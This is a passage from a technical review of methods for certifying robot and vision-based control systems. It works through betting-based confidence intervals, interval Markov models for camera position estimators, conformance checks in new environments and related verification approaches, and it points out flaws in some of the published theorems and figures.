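3. Run the trial, record its score y and multiply each candidate's wealth by 1 + λ(y − μ).
4. Discard any candidate whose wealth reaches 20. The certificate is the interval spanned by the rest.

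If μ is the true average, y − μ averages zero, and the wealth does not grow on average whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval therefore contains the true average throughout the test with at least 95 per cent probability, so the team can stop at any time. This holds for any simulators because the tester sets each stake before seeing the result.

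Suppose the only simulator predicts a success rate of 0.9, and the candidate is 0.5. If m and v are the predicted mean and variance, the full stake is

λ = (m − μ)/(v + (m − μ)²) = 0.4/(0.09 + 0.16) = 1.6.

Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2, so six successes in a row bring it to 34 and rule out 0.5. If the simulator had wrongly predicted 0.1, the stake would be −1.6, and the same six successes would shrink the wealth to almost nothing. The interval would then include 0.5 and be wider than necessary, but it would still be valid.

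Earlier methods for combining simulated and real trials have stricter requirements. One needs a correct assumption about the size of the gap between simulation and reality, and another needs matched pairs of simulated and real trials.

Chen and Weng tested their method on artificial data and on three robots: a humanoid following speed commands, a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum, and a wheeled robot with an arm that had to find a target. On average, the method's intervals were 51.6 per cent narrower than those of nine other methods, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 trials or fewer. Chen and Weng had no matching simulators for the four-legged and wheeled robots, so they used a collection of invented score distributions. Those results support the betting method but don't show whether simulating the robot's physics helps. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulator worked about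 as well as far larger collections of invented distributions.

Even with a perfect simulator, ruling out rare failures takes many real trials. For a candidate failure rate of 1 per cent, betting the largest stake that cannot make the wealth negative multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99 after each trial without a failure. Excluding that rate takes 299 consecutive trials without a failure. The certificate applies only to one policy under one distribution of test conditions, so a retrained policy needs new real trials.

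## A camera-based position estimator inside a verified control loop

In many control systems, the only learned part is a neural network that estimates the system's position from camera images. Engineers know the controller and the dynamics exactly, but they have no formula for how the network's errors depend on light, weather or dirt on the lens. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) replace the camera and the network with a table that gives a range for the probability of each size of error. A model checker, a program that calculates how likely a formal model is to meet its specification, then finds the lowest probability that these ranges allow. The researchers also test whether the ranges still hold in a new environment.

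Peper and colleagues use the mountain car as their running example. In this standard benchmark, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The network estimates the car's horizontal position from an image, and the controller receives the exact velocity. The researchers divide the possible positions and velocities into 1,008 rectangular tiles, and the estimation error, which is the true position minus the estimated one, into 11 cells, each 0.1 wide.

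### From counts to intervals

To fill in the table, they place the car in each tile, take 100 noisy images and count how often the error falls in each cell. They put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each observed frequency. The interval runs from the lowest probability at which a count that high would be plausible to the highest probability at which a count that low would be. At every sample size, these intervals contain the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence level, which normal approximations do not guarantee.

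The table below shows the calculation for one tile, with positions from −0.30 to −0.25 and velocities from 0.060 to 0.065. The training counts are invented. The new counts, which are used later, come from the paper's example. A count is "plausible" if its probability is at least 0.0023, which is the permitted error rate of 5 per cent divided by 22 (11 cells with two ends each).

| Error in estimated position | Training count | Interval for the probability | New count |
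|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to −0.3 | 11 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 3 |
| −0.3 to −0.2 | 25 | 0.14 to 0.39 | 7 |
| −0.2 to −0.1 | 39 | 0.26 to 0.54 | 11 |
| −0.1 to 0 | 25 | 0.14 to 0.39 | 7 |
| Each of the other seven cells | 0 | 0 to 0.06 | 0 |

The last row follows the usual convention for a count of zero. The published algorithm calculates intervals only for cells that occur in a tile's data. If the model gives the other cells zero probability, it is too optimistic, because an error with a probability of 0.05 has a 0.6 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 samples. If every tile had one such error, it would be absent from the data for about six of the 1,008 tiles.

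### The worst case that the intervals allow

The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process. Like the warehouse cart's transition table, it describes how a system moves from state to state, but it gives ranges instead of exact probabilities. It also contains choices without probabilities, because a tile covers many exact positions and velocities, and the same tile and error cell can lead to several next tiles. The model checker computes its result for the worst of these choices.

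The model checker similarly uses the worst case within the probability ranges. Suppose the car in the example tile reaches the goal with probability 0.50 if the error falls in the first cell, 0.80 in the second and 0.95 in the third or fourth. At the observed frequencies, its overall probability of success is 0.86. To find the worst case, the model checker first gives every cell its lowest permitted probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the cells with the lowest chance of success, filling each to its upper limit before moving to the next. Ignoring the seven empty cells, this gives the four cells probabilities of 0.23, 0.37, 0.26 and 0.14, and the car a success probability of 0.79. The model checker repeats this calculation for every tile, working back from the last step to the first.

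If errors in the empty cells always lead to failure, the figure falls from 0.79 to 0.51, because the ranges allow those cells a combined probability of 0.42. This is far too pessimistic. Whichever cells are empty after 100 samples, there is less than a 5 per cent chance that their combined probability exceeds 0.10. Adding this limit to the model would rule out most of the excess, but would introduce a further small chance of error.

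The list of possible next tiles is a weaker part of the method. The algorithm builds it by running the controller and dynamics from the corners of each tile and error cell. A neural controller might push left at every corner but right somewhere in between, and the model would then omit a real transition. In Peper and colleagues' experiments, the model covered all the real trajectories they examined, but it also contained many transitions that those trajectories never made. Only about a fifth of the transitions in either the model or the data occurred in both.

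### Confidence in the model, then probability of safety

The guarantee has two levels of probability. Let α be the chance that the training data produce a wrong interval, and β the highest failure probability that the model checker finds. The theorem states that

Pr over training data [ Pr over runs (the run succeeds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.31, for example, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 69 per cent of runs succeed. They should keep the two figures separate because each run has its own chance of failure, whereas if the intervals are wrong, they are wrong for every run of every car that uses the same network.

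Earlier certificates limited the distance between a component and a single reference distribution. Here the reference is a set of distributions, and the guarantee holds for every member of the set with no added term for distance. The worst distribution in the example has a TV of 0.24 from the observed frequencies. A TV margin of 0.24 would let the model checker move all 0.24 from the best cells to the first, lowering the success probability to 0.76 instead of 0.79. The intervals prevent this by limiting each cell separately. The difference grows over many steps because the model checker accounts for the controller's correction of errors, while the general TV bound does not.

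The published algorithm does not fully support the 95 per cent figure. The theorem requires every interval to be right, but the algorithm divides α only among the error cells within a tile, not among the tiles. Each tile may therefore have a wrong interval with probability up to 0.05, which allows an average of up to 50 faulty tiles out of 1,008. Dividing α among the tiles as well would fix this, but would make the intervals for the mountain car about 60 per cent wider.

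Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, do make this correction in a related method. They divide α among all pairs of a state and an output, including outputs that never occurred.

The analysis also assumes that samples from one part of a tile describe the rest, but the error distribution may vary within the tile. The model draws a new environment at every step, although real conditions persist from one step to the next. Suppose low sun affects 5 per cent of trips and spoils every estimate on those trips, and ten bad estimates in a row cause a crash. The true crash probability is then at least 5 per cent. In a model that draws each estimate independently with a 5 per cent chance of error, the probability that a given run of ten estimates is all bad is about one in ten trillion. Even if the interval extended to 15 per cent per step, the probability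 would be only about six in a billion.

### Checking one tile in a new environment

The intervals describe the environment where the engineers collected the training data. Peper and colleagues note that earlier probabilistic models of vision systems offered no guarantee for any other environment. Their check uses fresh data from a new environment to calculate the probability that the error distribution there lies within the old intervals. They chose a Bayesian calculation because an ordinary hypothesis test would only detect a difference between the environments.

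For each tile, the check has four steps:

1. Start with a count of 1 in every error cell, which makes all distributions over the cells equally likely.
2. Add the counts from the new environment. For the example tile, this gives 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8, followed by six more 1s.
3. Draw many random sets of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with these counts. Sets close to the observed frequencies come up most often.
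4. Calculate the share of these sets in which every probability lies within its interval. This share is the tile's conformance.

In the example, the new errors occur in almost the same proportions as the training errors, but the conformance is at most 0.46. Of the 39 counts, 11 are starting counts, and 7 of those are in cells where no error has ever occurred. The combined probability of these seven cells averages 18 per cent, and all seven stay below their limits in only 46 per cent of the draws. With ten times as many new samples in the same proportions, the conformance would be above 0.99.

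As in an equivalence test, too little data counts against the claim, so a tile with few new samples gets a low score. The score also depends on the starting counts, which have more weight when the cells are smaller.

### Two studies

In the first study, which has no camera, an agent starts at one corner of a 12-by-12 floor. It must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in at most 100 steps, without hitting the walls along two sides. The agent knows its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position includes random noise that shrinks as the agent approaches. Peper and colleagues divided the floor into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each, or 115,200 in all.

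With α = 0.05, the verified probability of success was 0.69 from the starting corner and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5). The agent succeeded in every simulated run without shift, and the 99 per cent confidence interval for its success rate began at 0.995. The verified probability is therefore a valid but loose lower bound on the success rate.

The validation test used 1,000 simulated runs in each of 14 environments. Four had no shift, and the other ten added a constant bias to the estimated waypoint.

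| Environments | Bias | Success rate | Median conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unshifted | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Ten shifted | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.00 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly, but this was an easy test. Every bias in the shifted group exceeded the 2-unit radius of the goal, so an agent that trusted its estimates would head for a point outside the goal. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below the range the model allowed, which began at 0.58. They excluded biases between 0 and 2.45 as inconclusive. The study does not show what result the check would give for a bias of 1, which might leave the agent successful on most runs while moving many tiles outside their intervals.

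Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In an experiment on tile size, the verified probability of success was 0.04 for tiles 1 unit wide, 0.07 at 0.8 units, 0.70 at 0.75 and 0.9998 at 0.5. The main results also use half-unit tiles and the same α, yet the verified probability is 0.69 from the starting corner and no higher than 0.84 from any of the ten starting points. The conformance at that tile size, 0.41, is also well below the 0.65 to 0.78 of the validation test. A different starting point or noise level might explain this, but the paper doesn't say. In one place it gives the variance of the training noise as a constant 0.5, and in another as 0.5 to 4.0. The tile-size experiment is good evidence that smaller tiles can strengthen the guarantee, but 0.9998 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

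The second study is the mountain car, with random noise added to the images. The model checker verified a success probability of 0.9991 from two states, one at position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 and the other at position 0.3 with velocity 0.06. The goal is at 0.45, so the car needs only about four more steps from either state. The paper reports no comparable guarantee for the climb from the bottom of the valley. It also reports no validation results for shifted images, so the only evidence that the check can detect a new environment comes from the agent without a camera.

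### From tiles to a whole system

Peper and colleagues score the whole system by taking the median conformance over the tiles. They considered the minimum but found it too sensitive to tiles with little data.

The median can hide serious faults. If the new data covered all 576 tiles, 287 of them could have a conformance of 0 and the median would still fall within the range of the good tiles. With perfect estimates, the agent needs only 18 steps to reach the goal from its starting corner, so a fault in a small group of tiles could affect every run. The experiments did not test for this because their bias affected the whole floor. A camera is more likely to fail in particular places, such as where the sun shines straight into the lens.

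Peper and colleagues state their second theorem, on safety in a new environment, for their "most conservative method", which uses the minimum of the tiles' scores. Even the minimum is too high, because the theorem needs the probability that every tile conforms at once. The check treats the tiles as independent, so that probability is the product of their scores. If a run crosses 18 tiles and each has a conformance of 0.78, the minimum is 0.78 but the product is about 0.01. For the product to reach 0.95, each tile needs a score of about 0.997.

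The theorem's wording also needs two corrections. It gives a success probability for the original environment, but the proof concerns the new one. Its outer probability is over possible validation data sets, whereas the conformance score is a degree of belief given one particular data set. The corrected claim is that, given the starting counts and the new data, the probability that runs in the new environment succeed at least 1 − β of the time is no lower than the probability that all tiles conform. This guarantee is useful, but it does not mean that the method will be right for 95 per cent of the data sets an engineer might collect.

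### Wide intervals and strong claims

In both studies, a smaller α produced wider intervals. The new environment was then more likely to fit within them, but the wider intervals also allowed more bad cases, so the model checker verified a lower probability of success.

Collecting more training data does not remove this conflict. With 10,000 samples in the example tile instead of 100, the second cell's interval would shrink from 0.14–0.39 to about 0.24–0.26. The guarantee for the original environment would improve, but a new environment in which that probability was 0.27 would fail the check, even if the change was harmless. The intervals measure uncertainty about the old environment, not how much change the system can tolerate. Scarbro and Mangal describe their intervals as guarding against changes in deployment, but that protection shrinks as the data set grows.

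As with the kernel distances, deriving the margin from the proof is safer. An engineer could widen the intervals until the verified probability of success falls to the level the specification requires, then check whether data from the new environment fit within them. Sampling error in the original environment would also matter less, because the engineer would be testing the wider intervals directly against the new data. Peper and colleagues describe an established method, perception contracts, that works in this order. It first calculates how accurate the estimator must be for the rest of the proof to hold.

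### Other ways to verify the loop

Scarbro and Mangal use the intervals while the system runs. Their shield tracks every probability distribution over the system's true state that is consistent with the intervals and the network's outputs so far. It allows an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under all of these distributions. The intervals cover each state separately, so they remain valid under a new control policy.

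They tested the shield on four simulated systems, with 200 runs per setting. In an aircraft taxiing task with 16 states, 25.5 per cent of runs failed and another 21.5 per cent got stuck because the shield blocked every action. With a simpler shield that used single estimates instead of intervals, 35.5 per cent failed and 15.5 per cent got stuck. In a task where 50 states produced only three different outputs, the interval shield reduced failures from 16 to 6 per cent, but 80 per cent of runs got stuck. The method was too slow for the two largest systems. Its formal guarantee also weakens with every step. If each action is safe with probability 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to 0.36 after 20 steps.

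Another approach bounds the size of the estimation errors instead of their probabilities. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions and uses sample trajectories to bound the error in each. It then calculates a set of states for each time step and shows, with high confidence, that the system stays within these sets throughout the run. Because the method samples whole trajectories, it allows errors at different steps to depend on one another, as they might when low sun lasts for a whole trip. The sampled trajectories must still come from the same conditions that the system meets in use.

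Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace only the camera, using a small network trained to generate the image it would produce in a given state. The network has separate inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. Their verifier calculates limits on what the controller can do for every combination of conditions within a chosen range. The resulting proof covers all of these conditions and is not probabilistic, but it applies only to the generated images.

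They tested this on an emergency braking benchmark. An earlier verifier, using a different image generator and grayscale images, had left 38 per cent of the starting states undecided. The new procedure settled all of them using that earlier generator. It also settled more than 80 per cent of starting states with colour images and the new generator, a setting for which no earlier results existed. "Settled" includes regions in which the verifier found a crash, so these figures do not measure how often the car brakes safely.

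Akinwande and colleagues tested their generator on images held back from training. It reproduced them better than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters, but this test does not bound how often a real camera would produce an image that makes the controller act differently. The interval table has a statistical link to the real system, with a stated confidence, because its samples include the real network's errors. However, engineers must collect new samples for every tile whenever they retrain the network. The image generator does not depend on the network, so they can reuse it to verify the retrained one.
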